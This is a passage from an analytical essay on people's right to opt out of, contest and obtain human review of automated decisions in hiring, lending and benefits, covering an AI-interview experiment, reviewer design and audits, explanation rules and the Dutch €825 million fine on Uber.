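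The setting also favoured AI. The jobs were entry-level, and recruiters could make an offer to anyone above a quality bar, so applicants weren't competing for places. PSG had no role in the analysis, but Jabarian took an unpaid advisory position there after the study.

The experiment suggests that offering a choice of interviewer costs little. Jabarian and Henkel's adjusted estimates for the Philippines are $2.48 per human interview and $1.30 per AI interview, excluding a fixed cost of $10,000 to set up the AI system. If 22% of 10,000 applicants choose a human, the interviews cost about $2,600 more than if the AI conducted them all. At the highest wages in the estimates, the difference is about $11,000. An employer that already has recruiters would struggle to argue that it can't afford this.

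### What a choice can reveal

Applicants who chose the AI had somewhat lower test scores, averaging 3.14 out of 6 in language and 47.5 out of 100 in analytical skills, compared with 3.37 and 49.8 for those who chose a human. An employer that noticed this pattern could start to treat the choice as evidence about an applicant. Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi model the consequences in their paper *Choice as Signal*, which Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarises.

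The model has three cases:

- **The firm ignores the choice.** Applicants pick the interviewer who will make them look better. More of them get hired, including some who are a poor match, so workers gain and the firm loses.
- **The firm uses the choice, but applicants don't know.** The firm hires more accurately and gains. High-ability applicants gain as well, and low-ability applicants lose.
- **Both sides know.** Applicants now also consider what their choice will suggest. The firm and high-ability applicants gain slightly, while low-ability applicants remain worse off than if the firm had assigned interviewers at random.

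A simplified example, which is not Jabarian and Reshidi's own model, shows how a choice can leave someone worse off. Suppose that 50 strong and 50 weak applicants each know how good they are. An accurate interviewer passes 90% of strong applicants and 10% of weak ones, while an erratic interviewer passes 70% of strong applicants and 30% of weak ones. A strong hire is worth 2 to the firm and a weak hire costs it 3, so a pass leads to a job only if the applicant is at least 60% likely to be strong.

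| Arrangement | Strong applicants hired, of 50 | Weak applicants hired, of 50 | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Choice, and the firm ignores it | 45 | 15 | 45 |
| Choice, and the firm uses it secretly | 45 | 0 | 90 |
| Choice, and both sides know | 45 | 5 | 75 |

Given a choice, strong applicants want the accurate interviewer and weak applicants want the erratic one. If the firm ignores this, both groups do better than under random assignment. Once the firm works out that only weak applicants choose the erratic interviewer, it rejects everyone who does, even those who pass the interview. If weak applicants know this, they choose the accurate interviewer too, and only 5 get through. Under random assignment, half of them would have had the erratic interviewer, and the firm could not have inferred from this that they were weak.

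Telling applicants how the firm uses their choice therefore recovers only half of what the weak applicants lost. The example exaggerates the effects, since real applicants are unsure of their own ability and choose for many reasons. But a strong applicant who picks the erratic interviewer for a reason unrelated to ability, such as a hearing impairment or an earlier appointment, is rejected along with the weak ones.

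The gains and losses in the three cases come from the model. The experiment recorded what people chose, how they scored, who got an offer and who stayed, but it didn't vary whether recruiters used the choice or whether applicants knew recruiters might use it. The first case can be compared roughly with the data, because the company told recruiters to apply the same criteria to everyone. Recruiters made 6,319 offers in total, and subtracting those in the other two groups leaves 1,236 in the choice group, an offer rate of 9.2%. If choosing had made no difference, a mix of 78% AI and 22% human interviews would have produced a rate of about 9.5%. The shortfall is small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign of the extra offers the first case predicts.

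The finding that combining human and AI screening works best also comes from a simulation. HCL Review's *AI Adoption as Screening Design* reports preliminary figures of about 7% more job offers and 24% fewer involuntary separations if the firm sees both a human and an AI interview for each applicant. These figures rest on estimates that humans and AI assess language skills with almost equal precision, and that AI assesses analytical ability more precisely. None of the three experimental groups required applicants to take both interviews, so the claim still needs a trial, which would also need to measure the burden of a second interview on applicants.

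### Who prefers an algorithm

The Philippine pattern, in which weaker applicants lean towards the AI, doesn't hold everywhere. *Consumer Preference for Algorithmic vs. Human Evaluation* (2024), a conference poster covering a series of studies, found that people with strong loan or rental applications had a stronger preference for evaluation by an algorithm. Its explanation is that strong applicants want consistency and weak ones want flexibility. That seems plausible for a loan, where a bad credit record needs explaining and a good one doesn't. A call centre might therefore take a request for a human as a sign of a strong applicant, while a bank might take it as a sign of a weak one, and people who opt out can't be expected to know how their request will be interpreted.

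In one experiment, many people accepted an algorithm even for a moral decision. Chugunova and Luhan (2024), in *Ruled by robots*, asked participants whether a human or an algorithm should redistribute income between them. More than 60% preferred the algorithm, and fear of human bias did not explain their preference. Yet participants regarded the humans' decisions more favourably. According to the Max Planck Institute for Innovation & Competition (2022), they accepted decisions that followed some principle of fairness, even one they didn't share, and reacted very badly to decisions that followed none. So whether someone chooses a human or an algorithm beforehand is a poor guide to whether they will accept the result.

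Expected bias matters more when people have a specific reason to fear it. In one set of experiments, unemployed women were more likely to let an algorithm assess their employment prospects when the alternative was a male assessor rather than a female one. In a field experiment, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) found that the gender gap in completing job applications narrowed when applicants knew that AI would assess them. Their survey evidence suggests that women expected bias from human evaluators. In the Philippines, 3.3% of applicants surveyed after an AI interview reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% after a human interview, though only 14% of those invited completed the survey.

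A right to a human is worth less to these women if the human is the person they were trying to avoid. An employer could let them choose the AI, but choosing it to escape bias might count against them. A process that combines AI and human evaluation can help without requiring a choice. Avery and colleagues found that evaluators who saw applicants' AI scores stopped rating women lower than men. They also estimated that the AI tool would have to be substantially biased against women to produce less gender diversity than human evaluation alone.

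Other people avoid AI by not taking part at all. In *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers, participation was about a quarter lower when jobseekers learned AI would do the matching. The 78% figure from the Philippines covers people who had already applied, most of them before they knew an AI might interview them, so it doesn't measure how many would avoid an employer known for AI interviews.

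### Keeping the choice from the decision-maker

The model implies that whoever decides a case should not know which route the person chose, and that the organisation should not use the choice in any score. This removes the penalty for opting out and may also make the choice more honest. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 remote workers to categorise images with the help of AI recommendations. The workers followed the recommendations less often when the person evaluating them could see whether they did, and their work got worse. Job applicants who think a recruiter can see their choice may likewise pick the interviewer that makes them look good over the one they need.

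The rule has some legal support. Treating someone's refusal of an automated decision as a sign of weakness would be the kind of detriment that the GDPR's consent exception rules out. California's privacy statute forbids businesses to retaliate against people, including job applicants, who use their rights under it. It's less clear that drawing a statistical inference from someone's choice counts as retaliation, so regulators would do better to explicitly ban the use of that choice.

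The Philippine experiment shows that a large organisation can hide the choice. For remote applicants, recruiters could see whether an AI had conducted the interview, but not whether the applicant had chosen the interviewer. Recruiters could infer little from the route because the company had also assigned many people at random. Only about 15% of remote applicants on the human route and 21% of those on the AI route had chosen their route. At the recruitment centres, recruiters knew what applicants had chosen because they had asked them to choose.

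Without random assignment, the rule is much harder to keep. If the AI interviews everyone except those who opt out, a human interview reveals that the applicant opted out. An employer could have a second recruiter decide from written transcripts of both kinds of interview, with the openings removed, but timing and phrasing might still reveal whether the interviewer was a human or an AI. This would also be slower than letting the recruiter who held the interview decide. Assigning some people to a human at random helps hide who opted out, but it requires more human interviews. If 5% of applicants opt out and the employer assigns another 15% to a human, three-quarters of the applicants interviewed by a human did not opt out.

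Hiding the choice from recruiters doesn't make the two routes equal, either. At the recruitment centres, when an AI held the interview, a better interview score raised an applicant's chance of an offer by 30% to 50% less than when a human did, and recruiters relied more on the language test. Someone who interviews well but writes poor English would therefore be better off with a human interviewer.

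An auditor would also have trouble proving a violation. The auditor could compare offer rates between people who chose a human and people assigned to one, among those with the same interview and test scores. But the auditor would need roughly 13,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point difference in an offer rate of about 9%. In the experiment, only about 2,800 people chose a human. For most employers, an audit would have to rely on access records that show who could see the choice, and on checks that no scoring model uses it.

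If an organisation can't hide a person's choice, it should avoid making their treatment depend on a choice. Chicago Booth mentions assigning the screening method arbitrarily as a way to protect vulnerable applicants, but someone with a stammer shouldn't be assigned to a voice system by chance. A small employer could have a recruiter check every proposed rejection before filling the post, and let applicants with stated grounds go to a human from the start. Someone other than the recruiter should assess those grounds and tell the recruiter only what practical arrangements are needed.

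A lender that can't check every refusal can offer review to applicants who ask for it. The applicant chooses only after the first decision, so the choice can't influence it. A request for review may even be evidence that the applicant qualifies. In the loan example, 20% of all refusals are wrong, but 40% of the people who ask for a review were wrongly refused, because people who know that they qualify are more likely to ask.

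## Making human review able to change the result

A request for review is useful as evidence only if the reviewer can act on it. In Michigan, 44% of the fraud findings with some staff involvement were still wrong. An organisation that adds a person to the process also has to give that person the means to reach a different answer, and then check whether they do.

### What a reviewer needs

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has worked through these conditions in more detail than most regulators. It published a consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention*, in March 2025 and the final guidance in July. The draft mainly concerns people who take part before a decision takes effect, which keeps the decision from being "solely" automated, but the authority notes that the same conditions matter when someone asks for a review afterwards. According to Digital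 Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the final version also covers reviewers' workloads, whether they have real authority to override decisions, and monitoring of how often they do so.

A reviewer first needs the authority to overrule the system and must know how to use it. In one of the draft's examples, a manager gets an automatic alert that an employee is underperforming. The manager sees that the alert concerns the wrong employee but was never told how to change anything in the system. A loan officer who has to ask the modelling team to reopen a file has nearly the same problem, because the officer can't change the result alone.

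Reviewers must also be able to disagree with the system safely. When Poland's public employment services introduced software that profiled unemployed people, the staff handbook warned that the system recorded every change. A trainer told staff not to correct profiles because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. Staff rarely overrode the software. Accepting a wrong profile apparently required no explanation, so it was always the safer choice. An organisation can remove this imbalance by asking reviewers for a short reason whether they uphold a refusal or reverse it.

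Targets can have the same effect without any threat. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists as a principle that overriding should not hurt a reviewer's career under a throughput metric. If upholding a refusal takes five minutes and reversing it takes 45 minutes of paperwork, each reversal will make the reviewer look less productive to a manager who counts closed cases.

The reviewer also needs information that the model lacked. The Dutch draft describes an algorithm that flags a warehouse employee for clocking in late on the day of a dentist's appointment. In another example, a misplaced comma makes an amount look like fraud. An address field may be empty because the person's address is protected. A human can resolve each of these cases with one extra fact, but only if the process lets them look for it or ask. But requests for more documents can be a burden, and the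 law restricts the use of sensitive data.

The authority sets no minimum time per case because the right amount depends on the decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests limiting the workload for each shift and giving operators no other tasks during oversight work. It also suggests letting operators halt the whole system, without reprisal, if they suspect a systemic fault. For a benefits officer who sees the same averaging error in ten files, being able to halt the system matters more than being able to correct those files.

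To be competent, a reviewer should be able to make the decision without the algorithm, and should know roughly how the algorithm reaches its results and how often it is wrong. If no single person meets both requirements, the Dutch authority suggests using a team.

The order in which reviewers see information also matters. A red risk score or the words "potential fraudster" at the top of the screen will affect how they interpret whatever they read next. The draft suggests having assessors make some decisions before the algorithm gives its output, and then comparing the two. Someone reviewing a loan refusal will already know that the system refused, but they can still read the applicant's statement and form a view before they see the 7%.

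### How often people catch a machine's mistakes

Expertise only partly protects reviewers from being misled by an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports the results of an experiment, published in *Radiology* in 2023, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from an AI. The suggestions were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These figures don't show how the same radiologists would have rated the same images unaided, but difficult cases alone probably don't explain gaps this large.

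Other experiments find much smaller effects. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. Members of the public followed incorrect advice from an AI in 9.0% of cases and cadets in 3.9%. The cadets were not correspondingly more likely to accept correct advice, so training that makes reviewers more sceptical may not make them better at telling good advice from bad.

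The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's annotations. As with the paperwork, they were less likely to correct a wrong annotation when doing so took extra work, even though nobody's career was at stake.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports that Sele and Chugunova found people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. This is worrying for anyone designing a review, which is supposed to concentrate human attention on the worst decisions.

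Some of this research probably exaggerates the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the task. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own work, and the studies that found bias under such conditions found much weaker evidence of it, although the radiologists are an exception.

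Judges often do the opposite. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, cites several studies in which judges frequently overrode an algorithm's recommendations. Overriding an algorithm doesn't prove good judgment, as the earlier studies of probation officers showed. But in one study, a subset of judges outperformed the algorithm. When researchers gave a model additional information, it became better at predicting those judges' decisions and worse at predicting the other judges' decisions. This fits the idea that the better judges were using relevant facts the algorithm didn't have.

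That may be the most useful finding for exit rights, because most of the other experiments asked people to check a recommendation without any new information. The radiologists, for example, had no earlier scans from the patients. A reviewer who rereads the file that the model scored is in much the same position. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against review of the existing file, but weaker evidence against review that starts with what the person has to say.

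### The objection that oversight gives false comfort

Green also argues that governments adopt algorithms despite known risks of error and bias because they expect a human to catch the mistakes. If the human can't, the oversight policy makes a flawed system look acceptable and lets the agency blame the reviewer for any harm. Green would require agencies to show evidence that their proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

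In 2020, the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades for Britain's school exams, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) notes that the group had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied.

Green's argument is a convincing reason not to deploy a doubtful system. The EDPS checklist similarly says that a system is not ready for use if it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm. Green's argument is a weaker reason to withhold review from someone the system has already refused. Abolishing the loan officer's review would not improve the score, and the applicant would lose the only chance of a correction. An organisation can accept both points by offering reviews without treating them as a reason to use a less accurate model.

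### What a review costs and when it is worth it

Suppose a system refuses 10,000 applications a month and 8% of those people ask for a review. At 30 minutes each, the 800 reviews take 400 hours, enough work for about three full-time reviewers if each spends 130 hours a month on cases. Suppose also that 160 of the 800 refusals were wrongful, and that the reviewers correct 70% of these but wrongly reverse 5% of the other 640. They would then correct 112 wrongful refusals, wrongly reverse 32 sound ones and leave 48 people wrongly refused.

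Let *B* be the harm that one corrected refusal avoids, *D* the harm that one wrongful approval does, and *K* the cost of the reviewers. The review is worth having if

*112 × B > 32 × D + K*.

At €40 an hour, *K* is €16,000.

| Harm from each wrongful approval | Harm a corrected refusal must avoid for review to pay |
|---|---|
| €0 | €143 |
| €1,000 | €429 |
| €5,000 | €1,571 |

For a benefit, the two kinds of error may involve about the same amount of money. If each error misdirects €800 before someone notices, the review prevents €64,000 of net error and costs €16,000. For a small loan, the result depends on how much the lender loses when an approved borrower defaults. If the lender loses €5,000 per default, the review is worthwhile only if the average corrected refusal is worth over €1,500 to the applicant and the lender combined. That is plausible for a loan that keeps a business open,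 but doubtful for one that buys a television.

Cutting the time per case saves money but can make the review harder to justify. Suppose that reviewers with only ten minutes correct 25% of the wrongful refusals instead of 70%, and still wrongly reverse 5% of the rest. The staff cost falls by two-thirds, to about €5,300, but the review now corrects only 40 wrongful refusals and still creates 32 wrongful approvals. If each wrongful approval does €1,000 of harm, a corrected refusal has to avoid about €930 of harm to justify the review, up from €429.

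Rising demand has a similar effect by accident. If a news report doubles the number of requests and the organisation hires nobody, either the time for each case halves to 15 minutes or the queue grows. A staffing plan should therefore include the minutes per case, the number of reviewers, and what the organisation will do if requests exceed the plan.

### What a reversal rate can and can't show

In the example, reviewers reverse 144 of 800 refusals, or 18%. Organisations like to publish this kind of figure, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to do so. They must report how many complaints they receive about their moderation decisions, the median time they take to resolve the complaints, and how often they reverse those decisions.

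The rate mixes three things. If *w* is the share of reviewed decisions that were wrong, *c* the share of those that reviewers correct, and *f* the share of correct decisions that they wrongly reverse, then the reversal rate *r* is

*r = w × c + (1 − w) × f*.

Very different reviews can produce the same rate.

| Situation, for 800 reviews | Wrongful refusals reviewed | Reversals | Wrongful refusals left standing |
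|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate system, careful reviewers (*c* = 90%, *f* = 1%) | 16 | 22 | 2 |
| Poor system, idle reviewers (*c* = 10%, *f* = 1%) | 160 | 22 | 144 |
| Poor system, the reviewers in the staffing example | 160 | 144 | 48 |
| Poor system, reviewers who reverse 18% at random | 160 | 144 | 131 |

A good lender could report a reversal rate of just under 3%, but so could a lender whose reviewers approve nearly everything the software did. A high rate is no more reliable as a sign of quality, because reviewers who reverse cases at random can match it.

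Comparing platforms is harder still, because *w* depends on who complains. A platform that lets users complain with one click will receive many weak complaints, so it may reverse a smaller share than a platform that makes complaining difficult. Ranking the two by their published rates could therefore favor the one that makes complaining difficult.

The override rate is still useful. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), which compares six American welfare systems, uses how often reviewers reject the algorithm's recommendations as one test of whether human oversight is nominal. If reviewers have rejected no recommendations in thousands of cases, somebody should find out why. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens likewise treats the override rate as a starting point for investigation.

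To learn more, the organisation has to test reviewers on cases where it already knows the answer. The Dutch authority calls this mystery shopping: the organisation plants misleading data or outputs, and checks whether reviewers notice. The EDPS recommends something similar, provided that the tests don't harm operators' performance or affect real people. Planted wrongful refusals give an estimate of *c*, and planted correct refusals give an estimate of *f*. The organisation can then rearrange the formula to find out how many of the real refusals were wrong:

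*w = (r − f) ÷ (c − f)*.

If the reversal rate is 18%, *c* is 70% and *f* is 5%, then *w* is 0.13 ÷ 0.65, or 20%. For the idle reviewers, a reversal rate of 2.8%, a *c* of 10% and an *f* of 1% also give a *w* of 20%. The planted cases reveal a fault that could not be seen from the published reversal rate alone.

The estimate is rough. If reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted wrongful refusals, the true *c* could plausibly be between 57% and 83%, which puts *w* between about 17% and 25%. For reviewers as idle as those in the second row, *c* and *f* are so close that 50 planted cases would give little information about *w*, though they would be enough to show that the reviewers weren't working. The planted cases must also resemble real ones, including in what applicants write. Fifty of them would add 25 hours to the 400.

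As a second check, another reviewer can decide a sample of cases again without seeing the first decision. The EDPS gives 10% as an example sampling rate for decision logs, which here would mean reviewing 80 cases a month and take 40 hours. The sample has to include refusals that reviewers upheld, because auditing only the reversals would teach staff the same lesson as the Polish handbook. The Dutch authority warns that monitoring can discourage assessors from questioning an algorithm, so the results are better used for training and staffing than for ranking individuals.

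### What the person needs in order to contest

Even a good reviewer depends on the refused person to give grounds for changing the decision, and an explanation often doesn't provide any. In the earlier example, the credit bureau tells a loan applicant that debts of €5,000 instead of €9,000 would have been low enough. If the applicant really owes €9,000, this is advice for a future application. It is a ground for complaint only if the applicant owes €5,000 and can prove it.

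Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish two uses of explanations, recourse and contestability. Recourse helps a person get a different decision next time, on the assumption that this one was right. Contesting a decision means arguing that it was wrong and should be undone. The two uses require different facts, because advice has to concern things a person can change, such as debts, whereas a complaint about discrimination usually concerns things they can't, such as ethnic origin or age.

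Huang and Grote also distinguish the evidence needed to trigger a review from the evidence needed to overturn a decision. Organisations should keep these standards separate. If an applicant says they have repaid a loan from another lender, that should be enough for a loan officer to review the decision. A receipt from that lender should then be enough to correct the record, but the bank should not demand it before starting the review.

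*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) identifies three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal. Two appeared in the Dutch examples: the data were wrong, or the system ignored a fact that changes the assessment, such as the drafts and version history of a student accused of cheating.

The third kind is disagreement between equally good models. Training a model involves many arbitrary choices, so a bank could have ended up with a different model that performs just as well overall but gives this applicant a different result. Suppose that 60 of 100 such models would refuse the applicant and 40 would approve. Whichever answer the applicant's data support, at least 40 of the models get it wrong, so a bank that picked one at random had at least a 40% chance of misjudging this person. The refusal may still be correct, so this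 seems a good reason to send the file to a loan officer rather than approve the loan automatically. Only the bank can train the other models, so the applicant can't get this evidence unless the bank reports it.

Standard explanation methods don't give a reviewer enough information to tell whether a particular decision is wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that when an explanation conflicts with common sense, it shows at most that the model errs on some case similar to the applicant's. For example, if a method indicates that asking for a larger loan would have improved the applicant's chances, something is probably wrong with the model, but the refusal may still be correct.

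The number of possible explanations also makes review difficult. Huang and Grote describe a model in which a rejected job applicant would still have been rejected if they were white or if they were a man, but would have got an interview if they were a white man. Ruling out discrimination therefore requires testing combinations of characteristics. Three such characteristics give 7 combinations to change, and ten give 1,023. An employer that chooses which explanation to give can pick a harmless one.

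Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people put a limited number of questions to the model. The loan applicant could enter the correct debt and see whether the refusal disappears. Stewart (2026) makes a similar proposal in *Beyond Explanation* and argues that it does not require disclosing the model's internals. People could use the answers to game the system. A borrower who learns that the score improves when "years at current address" exceeds three may be tempted to add a year. Limiting the number of questions and checking changed answers against documents can help prevent this. The risk is greater in fraud detection, so access through a licensed representative, similar to what Stewart suggests for high-risk fields, would suit a driver better than direct access.

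Stewart supports the proposal with 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions between 2012 and 2025. Among those with a result, people who obtained at least some of the evidence succeeded in 101 of 109 cases (93%), and people who obtained none succeeded in 1 of 11 (9%). This evidence is weaker than it looks. Stewart accepts that selection effects almost certainly explain part of the difference, since lawyers take on strong cases. Only 11 of the 28 cases where people obtained no evidence had finished, and if the other 17 all succeeded, the success rate for that group would be 64%. The coding may also explain some of the difference. In borderline cases, Stewart counted plaintiffs as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims, and people who can do that are more likely to win anyway.

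The study is more useful for its list of ways a challenge can fail. A person may not know why they were refused, or may know the reason but be unable to check it. They may have evidence but nowhere to take it, or may reach a reviewer who follows no stated standard. They may also win and find that nobody corrects the record. Most explanation rules address only the first problem. The Dutch authority's 2026 draft on explanations goes somewhat further. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* reports that the draft treats checking the data and challenging the decision as part of an explanation's purpose.

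### The Uber case

The largest fine so far for leaving humans out of decisions concerns Uber drivers. In 2020 the French human rights association Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained to CNIL, France's data protection regulator, on behalf of 171 drivers, and added to the complaint in 2021. The Dutch regulator led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

The Dutch data protection authority examined what Uber did between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software monitored how drivers behaved and how passengers rated them. If it detected signs of fraud, such as unnecessary detours that raised the fare or accepting trips without intending to complete them, it suspended the driver's account. Low ratings also led to suspension, and persistently low ones to permanent deactivation, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000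 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority found that no human intervened in these decisions, CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports.

In a decision dated 17 August 2026, the authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking the prohibition in Article 22 and for telling drivers too little about the automated decisions. It found that Uber had since stopped both violations. PPC Land calculates that the fine is a little under half the maximum of about €1.78 billion. The authority had already fined Uber €10 million in 2023 and €290 million in 2024 for other breaches that arose from the same complaint.

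Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Sterling) reports Uber's defence. Uber says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never permanently deactivated those accounts without human review. It denies ever automating permanent deactivation, which contradicts the authority's finding about low ratings. It also says its policies let drivers dispute suspensions, and that the fine is disproportionate because few drivers were affected, with 126 deactivated in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

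The figure of 126 covers only one year and one reason for suspension, which excludes suspected fraud. Neither it nor the number of complainants, 171, shows how many drivers lost income over the five years. The point about brief suspensions is better, since they do less harm than permanent ones, but a later review doesn't fully undo that harm. A driver who earns €120 a day loses €360 in a three-day suspension, and reactivating the account doesn't repay the money. The Swiss group PersonalData.io, which helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

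Because the authority found no human involvement, the case doesn't settle how much would have been enough. If an employee had confirmed each suspension in ten seconds from a screen showing only a fraud score, Uber would have had a slightly better argument, but under the authority's guidance the decisions could still count as solely automated. Uber's argument would have been stronger if the employee could see the route, check for a closed road, call the driver and leave the account open. That review might take ten minutes for a suspected detour.

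## Telling people about the exit and keeping it usable

Uber says its current policy gives drivers human review and a way to contest suspensions (Monterie, 2026, *AP legt Uber recordboete van 825 miljoen op*). The policy helps a driver only if she learns that software suspended her, knows she can ask for a person to review the decision, and can reach one. The Dutch authority's deputy chair said that drivers "were deactivated without warning" (Xinhua, 2026, *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*).

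### From the refusal to the reviewer

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a lender wrongly refuses 1,000 people, and that 80% of those who reach each step below get past it.

| Step | What stops people | People left, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning that software decided | The refusal looks like any other letter | 800 |
| Knowing that they can ask for a human | Only the privacy policy mentions it | 640 |
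| Finding the route | The link is three menus deep | 512 |
| Completing the request | Identity checks, long forms, a chatbot | 410 |
| Waiting for the answer | They borrow elsewhere or give up | 328 |
| Accepting the price of asking | A fee, a worse service, or fear of a black mark | 262 |

Each of the six steps loses a fifth of the people who reach it, so together they lose nearly three-quarters. If the reviewer corrects 70% of the wrongful refusals that reach review, 183 people get their loans. A perfect reviewer would raise that to 262. Getting 95% of people through each of the first three steps, with the original reviewer, would raise it to 307. On these figures, a lender that can afford only one improvement should rewrite its refusal letter rather than retrain its reviewers.

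### What Dutch residents know

The best recent evidence on the first two steps is a survey that the Dutch data protection authority commissioned and published in April 2026. The research firm Invior sent a questionnaire to 10,000 members of its citizens' panel in April 2025, and 1,480 completed it. PPC Land reports that 37% of respondents did not know they have a right to human intervention when a system makes an important decision about them, while 89% knew they could ask what an organisation does with their data and 81% knew they could have the data corrected or deleted.

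Even the 63% recognition figure may overstate how many respondents knew about the right. The questionnaire also listed an invented right, "not to be treated by a computer", and 37% of respondents believed it was real. If 37% of the people who had never heard of the right to human intervention also said it was real, only about 41% of respondents knew about it (0.41 + 0.59 × 0.37 ≈ 0.63). That estimate may be too low, because the invented right resembles the wording of Article 22, and some people who ticked it may have half-remembered the real one.

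The stated margin of error of 2.5 percentage points covers only random sampling error. The 85% who did not reply may differ from those who did, and an online panel probably underrepresents people who struggle with computers.

Respondents were also poor at guessing where algorithms are used. Invior described six situations and asked how likely it was that an algorithm had caused each one. Eighty-seven percent thought it probable for advertisements that follow someone around after a visit to a party shop's website, but only 39% did for repeated rejections by large employers, and 36% for a housing applicant who never gets invited to a viewing. The housing example was a real case, in which software miscalculated the income of a man called Jason and excluded him at the first selection. He discovered the error only because he asked for his data, which most people in his position would have had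 no reason to do.

Some organisations can't tell people about the exit because they don't know which of their decisions are automated. When the authority surveyed 1,600 Dutch companies, most were not entirely sure whether they used algorithms to process personal data, according to Security Management. An employer that buys an online assessment may not know how much of the scoring is automatic. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026) finds that AI use in recruitment is growing strongly, but that applicants still get inadequate explanations, for example in online assessments. The first thing to write is therefore an inventory of the organisation's own decisions.

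### Putting the exit in the refusal

In April 2026 the authority also published draft guidance on explaining automated decisions, and took comments until 26 May. Under the draft, an organisation must always make a general explanation available, usually before the decision, and give a personal one on request. According to PPC Land (2026), the personal explanation must cover the data that mattered, how the algorithm weighted them, any intermediate scores, and how these led to the result. The GDPR's usual one-month deadline applies, and an organisation that needs up to two more months must announce the delay within the first month.

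The draft gives the example of a Finnish man whose loan application was refused by a lender's system. When he asked for an explanation, he learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker. The draft also argues that organisations benefit from explaining decisions, because people who understand which factors matter can judge whether an objection is worth making.

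Much of the draft is about wording. It criticises a refusal that tells the applicant they scored high on "FEAT_1_V.0.1", and prefers one that tells them the size of the loan mattered most. It also cites an Amsterdam ruling against vague words such as "may" and "possibly". A language model's account of its own decision does not count as an explanation, because the model cannot inspect its own parameters. Before using a model, the organisation must find out whether any available technique can explain it well enough. Trade secrets or a risk of manipulation can justify a shorter explanation, but the organisation must say that it has left something out and why, and tell the person where to complain.

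The weakness of this scheme is that the general explanation usually sits in a privacy statement, which few people read, while the personal one goes only to those who ask. A job applicant who believes that a recruiter rejected them gets neither in practice. The draft does recommend layers, and Hogan Lovells lists what belongs in the first: that the decision is automated, what it is and what follows from it, the person's rights, and the most relevant data. All of that fits in the refusal itself. For the loan applicant with the outdated debt, it might read:

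> We have refused your application for a loan of €8,000. Software made this decision. The main reasons were the amount you asked for and the €9,000 of debts on your credit record. You can ask a loan officer to reconsider by replying to this message or calling the number below by 30 June and telling us what is wrong or missing. You don't need to send documents yet. We will answer within ten working days. Asking will not affect your credit record or any later application.

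The last two promises are the most likely to be untrue, so whoever writes the letter should check them with the people who run the reviews. Linklaters (2026) reports that the Dutch authority has found that organisations regularly answer requests for personal data late or not at all, and that it opened a formal investigation in early 2026. An applicant who needs those data to contest a refusal may still be waiting when the job or loan offer is gone.

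### How many people opt out

Few organisations publish how many people use their opt-outs, and the available figures mostly concern matters with lower stakes than a loan or a job. Delta Air Lines said in 2018 that fewer than 2% of passengers at its Atlanta terminal declined facial recognition. Even the regulator has lacked a figure for how often users switch to social media feeds that don't use profiling. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that the European Commission invited bids in August 2025 for research that would measure this, among other things. California requires businesses that handle the data of 10 million or more residents a year to publish how many requests they receive to opt out of data sales, but those counts leave out people who wanted to opt out and gave up before making a request.

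Low take-up doesn't by itself show that people are content. Delta's figure may have been only 2% because passengers liked boarding faster, but some may not have known they could refuse or seen how to, and others may have feared holding up the queue or annoying the staff.

How a choice is presented to people makes a large difference to how many use it. iPhones had long had a setting to limit tracking for advertising, but only a minority used it. In 2021 Apple made apps ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and most people refused. In England, patients can stop the health service from using their confidential records for research and planning. More than a million did so in June 2021, when a plan to collect records from family doctors was in the news. Not all of the increase came from people learning about the right, since the plan also gave them something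 new to object to, but the low numbers before then clearly didn't reflect a settled decision to share their records.

The Dutch survey is a more direct way to separate the explanations, because it asked people why they had stayed silent. Of all respondents, 19% had experienced an unfavourable decision that the organisation could not explain, such as a rejected job application, a blocked account or a refused loan. The question didn't establish that software had made the decision. Of that 19%, 44% complained to the organisation, 5% went to the authority, and 39% did not complain at all.

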